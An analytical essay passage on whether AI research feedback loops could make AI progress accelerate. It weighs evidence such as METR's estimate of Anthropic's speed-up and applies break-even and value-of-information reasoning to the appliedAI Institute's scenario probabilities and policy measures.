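One compounding effect is multiplication. Suppose a developer gets four times as much computing power and finds algorithms that use it three times as efficiently. A training run can then do what would previously have taken 12 times the developer's original computing power. That is more than the two gains added together, but neither gain has increased the other. The algorithms would have been three times as efficient on the old chips too.

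On some scales, the extra gain from combining drivers disappears. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Its estimate works out to about 4.5 points per doubling of training compute. If better algorithms count like extra compute, as the paper assumes, the chips add 9 points, the algorithms add 7, and the two together add 16.

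People also say that drivers compound when a common cause, such as an investment boom, strengthens them all, even though none of them has strengthened another.

Feedback occurs when the output of one round of progress becomes an input to the next. A better model helps researchers find better algorithms, which make the next model better still, and that model helps the researchers more.

You can tell which relationship holds by imagining that one driver stops advancing while nothing else is directly changed. If the developer got no more chips, its algorithms could still become three times as efficient. If robotics stalled during an investment boom, the boom would still speed up the other drivers. But if there had been feedback and AI stopped helping with research, progress on architectures and agents would slow too.

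### A loop and its threshold

Take a very simple loop. Something outside it, such as a new generation of chips, doubles AI capability once. The more capable AI helps researchers, which leads to *r* further doublings. Those lead to *r*² more, and so on. For *r* below 1, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*).

The original doubling becomes 2 doublings in total at *r* = 0.5, 5 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a doubling, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five. At *r* = 1 every round is as large as the last, so the total has no limit, though in practice something else would stop it.

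This makes it dangerous to average the inputs. Suppose a forecaster thinks *r* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, which would give totals of 2 and 10 doublings. The expected total is 6 doublings, but if she averages *r* first, she gets 0.7 and a total of only 3.3. If she had defined acceleration as more than five doublings, she would rule it out using the averaged *r*, even though she thinks it has a 50% chance.

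A real loop has several links, and *r* is their product. With three links of 0.9 each, *r* is 0.73 and the total is 3.7 doublings. If each link strengthens to 0.95, *r* rises to 0.86 and the total to 7. An expert assessing one link at a time would report three small improvements, even though together they almost double the total.

Over a fixed period the threshold is less dramatic, because the later rounds may not have time to happen. How much less depends on how long a round takes:

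| *r* | Doublings in the long run | After three years, if a round takes six months | After three years, if a round takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| 1.0 | no limit | 7 | 37 |

With six-month rounds, an *r* of 1.1 would give 9.5 doublings in three years, which is more than at 0.9 but not an explosion. A forecaster with a 36-month horizon therefore needs to know how long each round takes as well as how strong the feedback is. If each round has to wait for a long training run or a new data centre, crossing the threshold may make little difference within the 36 months.

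Feedback also raises the probability of acceleration in the running example. Suppose the drivers' overall percentages stay the same, but when research automation accelerates, the chance that agents accelerate rises from 40% to 60% and the chance for architectures rises from 30% to 45%. If acceleration requires research automation and either architectures or agents, its probability is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.55) = 39%, compared with 29% when the drivers were independent. The equal-weight average stays at 35%.

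### Loops through money and through software

One feedback loop in AI development runs through investment. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the world economy, investment pays for chips and research, which together determine the amount of effective compute. More effective compute lets AI take over more kinds of work and supplies more digital workers for each kind. This raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

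A lot depends on how much effective compute AI would need to do every task. Nobody knows this figure, so users of the simulation can choose it. They can also choose how well AI substitutes for people and how expensive it is to expand capacity quickly. The simulation then projects the economy's path under those assumptions, and in some cases growth accelerates.

Epoch AI lists several weaknesses in its simulation. It leaves out data and treats algorithmic progress as a single number that is the same for small and large models. Its investor is a benevolent planner who, in the basic version, knows the future. Real investors have doubts that would probably reduce investment, so Epoch offers an optional setting to account for them.

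The feedback loop in which revenue from better AI funds more computing capacity is also slow. If a data centre takes two to four years from decision to operation, as the appliedAI Institute says, that revenue can add new capacity only about once every 36 months. A single company can move faster by renting existing chips, but much of the capacity it gains is then lost to other users.

A loop through software could turn much faster, because nobody has to build anything. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, study what happens once AI can do all of AI research. They wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation, as a sequel to work by Eth and Davidson from 2025. Four quantities determine their result:

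- the initial speed-up when automated researchers start work
- the returns to software research, also called *r*, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when the research effort put into it doubles
- the diminishing returns to parallel labour, since a thousand researchers working side by side achieve less than a thousand times as much as one
- the distance to the limits of software, beyond which no algorithm could do better on the same chips.

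This *r* differs slightly from the one in the simple loop, but it has the same threshold of 1. Automated researchers are software, so doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last until the limits are near, and if it is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

Even then, progress can be unusually fast for a long time. In an invented example, automation makes progress five times as fast, and each doubling of efficiency then slows it by 7%. After ten doublings, progress is still about 2.4 times as fast as before automation. For a three-year plan, the initial speed-up can therefore matter more than whether *r* is above or below the threshold.

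Eth and Davidson argued that the returns could well be high enough for progress to keep accelerating. Davidson and Houlden's sequel adds the other three quantities. As they acknowledge, both papers draw heavily on one earlier set of estimates, so the two papers' agreement about *r* is weak evidence.

The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments. If a company had a hundred times as many automated researchers but the same chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments. In 2025 Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

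The AI Futures model includes this queue, so its feedback loop depends mostly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. An AI with better taste learns more from each experiment, which leads to a more capable AI with even better taste. Progress speeds up only if taste improves fast enough to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find.

The objection to this model is that taste is very hard to measure. One of the few figures comes from Anthropic, which compared its AI's research decisions with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. This suggests that taste is improving, but nobody knows how to convert a 64% win rate into a speed.

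### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, tried to measure the loop link by link. They describe each link by an *elasticity*, the percentage by which an output grows when an input grows by 1%. AI progress accelerates without outside help if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

The return to research is estimated at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while the effort that goes into research (people and computing power) has also roughly tripled. The effect of algorithms on capability is set at 6.5, which is equivalent to 4.5 ECI points per doubling. For the product to reach 1, the remaining link, from capability to research productivity, would have to be at least 1 / 6.5 = 0.154. Each additional ECI point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8,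 would then have to make research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but even 9% is below 15%. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

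A loop that isn't self-sustaining can still accelerate progress. Their figures give a loop strength of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.59. In their model, a loop that stays at this strength eventually makes capability grow 1 / (1 − 0.59) = 2.4 times as fast as it would without the loop. This is the formula for the simple loop, applied to growth rates. Most readers of a scenario report would call that accelerated progress, though it would still depend on the numbers of people and chips continuing to increase.

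The verdict also depends on a number that researchers have measured very differently. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how quickly algorithms improve. If we put these into their formula and leave everything else as it is, the threshold moves a long way:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per ECI point, % | Loop strength if the actual gain is 9% |
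|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (an estimate for small models) | 42 | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold (the same study, largest models) | 18 | 0.5 |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 15 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold (a 2026 estimate that includes all stages of training) | 7 | 1.2 |

With the tenfold estimate, the loop is already past the threshold. At sixfold a year, the highest rate that Bengio and colleagues consider, the threshold would be about 9%, almost exactly equal to the rough estimate of the actual gain. The average loop strength in the table is 0.6, but the value in the last row is above 1.

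The 9% figure may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the link: multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI by a factor for the value of better AI relative to more AI. In older data, that factor is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend about half their research budget on running AI for the link to reach 0.154, and at 0.15 the whole budget wouldn't be enough. Companies don't publish this share. OpenAI reported that the part of its research computing power that goes to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but didn't report the starting level.

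In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, while the economists' figures imply only 1.7 times. If he means strength in the same sense, his estimate implies an *r* of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress only 11–25% faster. Naam admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

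He bases his case partly on diminishing returns, and others have reached similar conclusions. According to the blog post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each further unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They also think ideas in AI research are probably becoming harder to find.

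### Where a loop can get stuck

A loop can be strong at first and then weaken because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain. Making it infinitely efficient would cut the total to 50, only a 2-fold gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until the part that AI can't improve also advances.

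Chips could stop the loop in a less obvious way. Consider again the developer with four times the computing power and algorithms three times as good. In the usual formula, capability is algorithms times compute. Better algorithms alone would multiply capability by 3, and both changes together would multiply it by 12. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme alternative, in which algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them:

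capability = min(algorithms, compute) × compute.

If both start at 1, the two changes together still give 3 × 4 = 12, but better algorithms alone now give 1 × 1, which is no gain. When compute and algorithms both grow, as they have for years, the two formulas can give identical results. But with a fixed stock of chips, a software loop can run under the usual formula and stops immediately under the alternative.

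A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements helped large training runs more than small ones, so the truth is probably between the two formulas. Large runs may have benefited more partly because researchers had little reason to look for algorithms suited to scarce chips while chips were becoming more plentiful. AI working with a fixed supply of chips might look for such algorithms.

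The supply of easy ideas could also run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that can pick only low-hanging apples. The robot helps with the harvest, but buying more robots doesn't bring in the apples they can't reach.

METR tested this with a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. From interviews with two of them, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% improvement. Most of that time goes into ideas that fail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an advanced record, and that they made only small contributions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements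 at first, but their progress roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars.

A contest that people have worked on for years is a harsh test for AI, because they have already found most of the easy improvements. Other parts of AI research may have had much less attention. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI became good at mathematics by pursuing low-hanging fruit with enormous persistence, and that AI research is similar enough for the same to happen there. Patel and those who compare AI research to picking apples seem to agree about what AI is good at, but they disagree about how many easy improvements remain.

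Finally, a loop can accelerate without making AI much more useful elsewhere. Agents learn fastest when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, coding and making training more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to such tasks is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The appliedAI Institute's accelerated scenario includes both AI contributing to AI research and very powerful general-purpose systems becoming possible. A narrow loop might lead to only the first.

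### Evidence from inside the companies

Until the autumn of 2026, the public evidence pointed to a modest speed-up. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough for a large acceleration. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research is done by AI. Using ratings by its own models, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But the company found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress.

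Naam read OpenAI's data similarly. According to the summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he took the results to show that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, and he saw no sign that AI progress had sped up.

On 5 November METR published a report with contrary evidence. Its researchers had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, results for unreleased models, and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

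Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall estimate has Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff still use AI mainly as an assistant, and its fully autonomous contributions are small.

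The difference from Naam's reading may come mostly from the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that one could read the public models alone as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. He also notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that a later estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once METR included newer internal models. Forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

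The 1.9 figure warrants caution. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much better the models are at other work. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so, according to Infobae, the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

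Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable concern, but the redacted parts include much of what an outsider would need to judge bottlenecks. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months but wasn't confident about this, having changed its mind several times during the work.

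If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI's help would be 1.18 times as fast as before. AI then multiplies the pace by 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6, which in the simple loop requires an *r* of about 0.4. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times gives an *r* of about 0.2 to 0.5. These values are mostly above Naam's and a little below the 0.59 that Cunningham and colleagues' rough numbers imply.

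This doesn't show that the loop is safely below the threshold, because the calculation assumes that *r* has been constant for long enough for the pace to settle. If *r* had recently risen past 1, progress would also have been about twice as fast at some point, and a single measurement taken then would look the same. A second measurement in 2027 would help more than a very precise one now, because the pace should stay near 1.9 if *r* is constant at 0.4 but rise if the loop is stronger. METR thinks that automating more of the research could speed up progress further. Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

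### Why the share of AI-written code doesn't measure research speed

The figures that companies publish most often look far more dramatic than a doubling:

| Measure at Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | 80%, up from less than 5% |
| Code merged per engineer per day | about 8 times the 2024 level |
| Productivity with the best internal model, by staff's own estimate | about 12 times |
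| Pace of model improvement, by METR's estimate | about 2 times |

The first row comes from Anthropic, as reported in *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. A share can't rise above 100%, so it is a poor measure of speed once it gets high. If AI writes 80% of the code, people may be finishing five times as much work or the same amount as before. The share also doesn't show whether the code was worth writing.

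Even a real gain in coding speed produces a smaller gain in research speed, because coding is only part of research. In a hypothetical project, writing code takes 30% of the time, planning and interpreting results takes 30%, and running experiments takes 40%. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 0.30 / 8 + 0.70 = 74% of the original time, so research is 1.36 times as fast. Even instant coding would make research only 1.43 times as fast.

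The same arithmetic shows how staff can feel 12 times as productive while the company moves twice as fast. If AI made *all* the human work in this project 12 times as fast, the project would take 0.60 / 12 + 0.40 = 45% of the original time, and research would be 2.2 times as fast. Almost all of the remaining time would be spent waiting for experiments. METR considered the twelvefold figure very weak evidence because it came from informal polls that staff put little effort into answering.

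Spending on AI has a similar weakness. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Researchers presumably think the agents are worth the money, but spending is an input to research, not a measure of its output.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could instead measure the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also suggest an experiment that gives some teams more researchers and others more computing power, though that would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, computing power is limiting the loop, however much code the AI writes.

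## When a single number is enough for a decision

Someone deciding whether to prepare for accelerated AI progress only needs to know whether its probability is high enough to justify the preparation.

Suppose a measure costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that would occur only if progress accelerates. Acting costs *C* whatever happens. Waiting costs *L* with probability *p*, or *p* × *L* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average if

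*p* > *C* / *L*.

The ratio *C* / *L* is the *break-even probability*. A measure that costs €4 million and prevents a loss of €10 million breaks even at 40%. In the running example, her decision at this price depends on the combination rule. Averaging the drivers gives acceleration a 35% chance, so she should wait, while the fastest-driver rule gives 83%, so she should act.

If the measure costs only 1, it breaks even at a probability of 10%. She should then act whether she uses the average, the fastest-driver rule or the rule that requires research automation plus either architectures or agents, which gives 29%. She should wait only if she believes the slowest-driver rule, which gives 1.2%.

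By the same reasoning, a reader who thinks the appliedAI Institute's 45% should be 30% would decide differently only on measures that break even at a probability between the two.

The calculation assumes that the measure prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the break-even probability doubles. The calculation also assumes that the measure is useless without acceleration, which is often false. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, for example, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

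Imagine a programme that would cut those losses by a tenth, and leave out the moderate scenario for simplicity. The programme would save $4.6 billion in the slow world and $7 billion in the rapid one. At a cost of $4 billion it pays in both worlds, and at $8 billion it pays in neither, so the probability of rapid progress is irrelevant. It matters only for costs in between. At $5.8 billion, for example, the programme breaks even at 50%. (A careful planner would use average losses instead of medians, and the averages may be higher. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses in the rapid world would reach $93 billion or more.)

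### What the appliedAI labels leave out

The appliedAI Institute proposes 33 measures and labels each one. Twenty are "No regret", eight are "Conditional (95%)", which covers scenarios where AI progress continues at its current pace or accelerates, and five are "P3-Only (45%)", which covers only acceleration.

These labels give *p* but not *C* or *L*. The appliedAI Institute scores its measures on impact potential, probability and urgency, and the web edition adds feasibility and the quality of the evidence. Neither version scores cost. Impact potential is closest to *L*, but the institute defines it as the scale and severity of the problem, which doesn't show how much of the problem the measure would remove.

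The term "no regret" is therefore stronger than its definition. The institute uses it for measures that Europe will need in every scenario, and assigns them a probability of 1. But a needed measure can still fail, or cost more than it saves. One of the twenty measures is a set of "moonshots", ambitious European research projects on new AI architectures. Many such projects fail, and a government that had spent billions on one might well regret it. Another is a set of templates to help public bodies buy AI systems faster. The templates cost little, so the label fits them better.

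The five measures with the 45% label differ just as much. One is a simulation of new social systems, such as variants of a basic income. It would take some researchers' time, and might break even at a probability of 1% if it helped a government avoid even a small part of a social crisis. Another is a separate, verified communications network for strategically important organisations. If that cost half as much as the losses it prevented, it would break even at 50%, so a 45% chance of acceleration wouldn't justify it. The PDF study lists the simulation at 45% in its description but at 95% in the priorities table. Because the simulation would cost so little, this slip probably doesn't affect whether it is worth doing.

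Decisions based on the 95% label are even less sensitive to the forecast. If a plateau had a 15% chance instead of 5%, the label would change to 85%. This would affect only measures that cost between 85% and 95% of what they save, and these barely pay for themselves anyway.

The labels also leave out any value a measure has outside the scenarios they cover. Preparing for cyberattacks by AI agents would still be useful on a plateau, although its 95% label implies otherwise. The appliedAI Institute expects attackers to use AI in that scenario too, and today's agents would still be available to them.

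Finally, the break-even rule adds up costs and savings without accounting for who bears the costs. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It says governments owe the public an explanation, especially when a policy has large and uneven costs. The essay's example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly because of a speculative future risk.

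The essay is about the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad, and it accepts that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. That distinction is also useful for scenario probabilities. A firm that spends its own money because it believes the 45% estimate has to convince only its owners. Most of the institute's measures are for governments and EU bodies, which would have to defend them to people who never accepted the forecast and can't recompute it.

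### One choice, made now

A forecaster may be unsure about the probability itself. Suppose she thinks a well-informed person would put the probability of acceleration at either 20% or 70%, depending on some fact she doesn't know, such as how badly a chip shortage would hold back automated researchers. She considers the two figures equally likely, so her average is 45%.

For the measure that costs 4 and prevents a loss of 10, waiting would cost 2 on average if the right probability is 20%, and 7 if it is 70%. The average of the two is 4.5, the same as if she were certain of 45%. Acting costs 4 either way, so she should act. Only the average probability matters for a single choice she has to make now. This is the best argument for the appliedAI Institute's decision to publish point estimates "for decision-making clarity".

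Caution about large losses doesn't change this. A small firm that would go bankrupt after losing 10 might sensibly pay 4 even if acceleration had only a 30% chance, because bankruptcy is worse than the sum of money suggests. Its real *L* is therefore larger than 10, but how unsure it is about the 30% still makes no difference.

The argument fails if she can learn more before she chooses:

| | Act now | Never act | Learn first, then choose |
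|---|---|---|---|
| Right figure is 20% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Right figure is 70% | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Average of the two | 4 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Right figure is known to be 45% | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |

Learning first lowers the expected cost from 4 to 3, so she should be willing to pay up to 1 for the information. If everyone already knew that the right figure was 45%, she would gain nothing by waiting. So if two forecasters publish the same 45%, one may have good reason to act at once and the other to commission a study.

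Learning takes time, and a delayed measure may prevent less. In this example, she should still learn first if the delayed measure would prevent at least about 7.1 of the 10. Otherwise, she should act now, even though she has a 50% chance of wasting the money.

Some measures lose almost all their value if they start late. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, suggest that governments can wait for visible economic effects before activating help for displaced workers. But expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislation and administration, so that work has to begin earlier. In the example, a government could spend up to 1 on this groundwork if a later decision to act would then still prevent the whole loss.

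### Which driver is worth learning about

The sensitivity measures used earlier rank drivers by how much uncertainty they account for. But learning about a driver is worthwhile to a decision-maker only if it could change what she does.

Suppose again that acceleration requires research automation plus architectures or agents, which gives it a 29% chance, and that the loss is 10. If the measure costs 4, she should wait, because waiting has an expected cost of only 2.9. Suppose instead that she can first find out whether research automation will accelerate, which has a 50% chance. If it will, the chance of acceleration rises to 58%, so she would act and pay 4. If it won't, acceleration is impossible and she pays nothing. Her expected cost is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the information saves her 0.9.

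The same calculation for the other drivers and for other prices gives:

| Cost of the measure | Best choice without learning | Saved by learning about research automation | Agents | Architectures | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Act | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Act | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Wait | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the measure costs 1, learning whether agents will accelerate can't change the decision. Even if they don't, the chance of acceleration is still 15%, above the break-even point of 10%, so the decision-maker would act anyway. If the measure costs 6, learning about any single driver can't change the decision either. Even the most favorable news about research automation raises the chance of acceleration only to 58%, and she would need 60% to act.

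Learning about two drivers can still help at that price. There is a 20% chance that research automation and agents both accelerate, in which case overall acceleration is certain and she should pay the 6. If research automation accelerates but agents don't, overall acceleration depends on architectures and has a 30% chance, so she should wait. Learning about both drivers lowers her expected cost from 2.9 to 2.1, although learning about either alone would save her nothing. An organisation that drops every signal that wouldn't change its plans on its own could therefore drop two that would change them together.

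In this example, the swing factor is also the most valuable driver to learn about whenever any single driver is worth learning about. This need not hold in general, because organisations with the same forecast can have different break-even points. A study of AI agents may be worth paying for if an organisation is considering an expensive investment, but not if it is considering a cheap contingency plan.

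### "Means are misleading"

Some people think uncertainty about a probability is a reason to lower it. In 2022, Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* replaced the single percentages in Carlsmith's chain of six premises with distributions. His best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and he concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. He called this a very radical claim for the essay contest he had entered, where the error bars under discussion ran from 7% to 35%.

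Bates wrote that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty in a chain of conditional probabilities covers several orders of magnitude. For example, suppose a chain has two independent premises, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives four equally likely results: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The risk is below 10% in three of the four cases, so the typical world is fairly safe.

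The average of the four results is 25%. That is exactly what she would get by using 50%, the average for each premise, and multiplying 50% by 50%. For independent quantities,

E[*X* × *Y*] = E[*X*] × E[*Y*],

where E is the average. Making the distributions wider while keeping their averages the same makes the typical result smaller, but the average of the product doesn't move. A wide spread is therefore no reason in itself for someone who must decide now to use a lower number.

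The 1.6% is lower mainly because it is a geometric mean of odds, which gives less weight to a few very dangerous worlds than an ordinary average does. In the two-premise example, this kind of mean gives about 13%. Suppose a measure costs 1.5 and would prevent a loss of 10. A planner who used 13% would wait, because she would calculate an expected loss of only 1.3, when the true expected loss is 2.5. There are arguments for the geometric mean when pooling the opinions of several equally informed forecasters, but choosing under one's own uncertainty is a different problem.

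Dependence between the two premises does change the average product. If their probabilities are always both high or both low, the average rises from 25% to 41%. If one is high exactly when the other is low, it falls to 9%.

Bates is right that the average leaves out important information. For the measure that costs 4, a planner who knows only the average risk of 25% should wait, at an expected cost of 2.5. If she could first find out which of the four worlds she is in, she would act only in the one with an 81% risk, and her expected cost would drop to about 1.5. Bates recommended that funders put far more effort into finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. That recommendation is sound, and it doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure.

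### Ranges, and plans that tolerate them

A forecaster may refuse to give even an average. She might say only that the chance of acceleration is between 25% and 60%, without claiming that the middle of the range is more plausible than the ends. Theories of *imprecise probability* allow this and represent her opinion as a set of probabilities.

A range is enough whenever the break-even point lies outside it. With a loss of 10, she should pay for a measure that costs 1 and reject one that costs 7, whichever figure in the range is right. If the measure costs 4, the decision depends on which figure is right. If she planned for the worst and used 60%, she would accept every measure that breaks even below 60%, including many that are probably a waste of money. A narrower range would help if she had evidence for one.

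She could also look for a better option. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making* for situations in which people can't agree on probabilities. Analysts test a proposed plan in many simulated futures to find the conditions under which it fails, then change it so that it fails less often or less badly. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in any particular one.

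In the example, suppose there is a partial preparation that costs 1 and prevents 6 of the 10:

| Option | Total cost without acceleration | Total cost with acceleration | Cheapest on average if the chance of acceleration is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | below 17% |
| Partial preparation | 1 | 5 | 17% to 75% |
| Full measure | 4 | 4 | above 75% |

Every probability from 25% to 60% now leads to the same choice, including the 29% and 35% from the running example and the institute's 45%. The partial preparation is also never more than 1 worse than the best option for the future that occurs. Waiting can be 6 worse, and the full measure can be 4 worse.

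Not every problem has such an option; half a power line, for example, is useless. The result of a robustness test also depends on which futures the analysts include. If they add a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, a measure that costs 4 and would prevent it breaks even when the catastrophe has a probability of 0.4%, and hardly anyone can say whether the chance of an unprecedented event is above or below that. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection to the common argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. They write that, taken to extremes, the argument can justify almost any precautionary spending. The harm from preparing too much is easy to overlook because nobody can count the research that a badly designed rule prevented.

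Robust planning still uses probabilities, because someone has to decide which futures are likely enough to include. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as "point estimates to optimize around". They compare this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Yet the same review recommends that security policy assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared would do far more harm than building evaluation capacity for AI systems too early. This break-even argument has a low ratio of *C* to *L*, and it works well for evaluation teams and contingency plans. The ratio is higher for a decision to spend tens of billions on computing infrastructure, so the probability matters there.

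### What decision-makers can rely on

Sarma and colleagues also rate the signals that officials commonly hear about. They give a high rating to trends in computing power, corporate capital investment, and the shift of AGI forecasts toward earlier dates. They give a medium rating to the assumption that larger training runs will keep improving models in a regular way, and a low rating to specific dates for AGI and forecasts of its economic impact. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict.

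The low rating for dates is easy to defend. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. The two milestones sound similar, but their medians in the newer survey are almost 70 years apart. A ministry that had built its plans around either of the earlier medians would have had to redo them a year later.

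The high rating for the *direction* of the forecasts seems generous. According to the review, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. If so, several groups moving their dates forward may be weaker evidence than it looks. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the human researchers directed them, checked facts and revised the text.

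By this standard, part of the basis for the appliedAI Institute's 45% estimate is weak. The first reason the institute gives is company leaders' forecasts, which are specific dates from people who are also trying to raise money for the systems they predict.

Sarma and colleagues also argue that officials make little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a forecast of 20% whether their own actions would change that probability. The break-even rule has the same gap, since it takes *p* as given. That is reasonable for a manufacturer but not for a government that could slow AI development. Suppose an agreement between states cost 2 and lowered the chance of a loss of 10 from 45% to 20%. It would reduce the expected loss by 2.5, so it would be worth having even if it did nothing to limit the loss when acceleration came. International coordination on AI safety is one of the institute's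 measures, but its 95% label doesn't account for this kind of benefit.

Forecasts can also affect what they predict. The review's example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly chips improve. The semiconductor industry then used it as a timetable, and companies invested to keep up with it. If enough investors believe that AI progress will accelerate, their money may help speed it up.

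### Keeping the number up to date

A point estimate stays useful only if someone revises it. The appliedAI Institute has listed events that should prompt a revision. When one occurs, its staff are supposed to review the evidence within two weeks, reassess the affected driver and revise the probabilities. If a probability moves by more than five percentage points, the institute will publish an explanation.

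Events in 2026 exposed problems with this list. One trigger in the PDF study, reports from several laboratories that AI writes most of their code, had already been met before publication. In the web edition, the appliedAI Institute instead requires that AI write most of the *research* code, but no one can apply that condition unless companies count research code separately.

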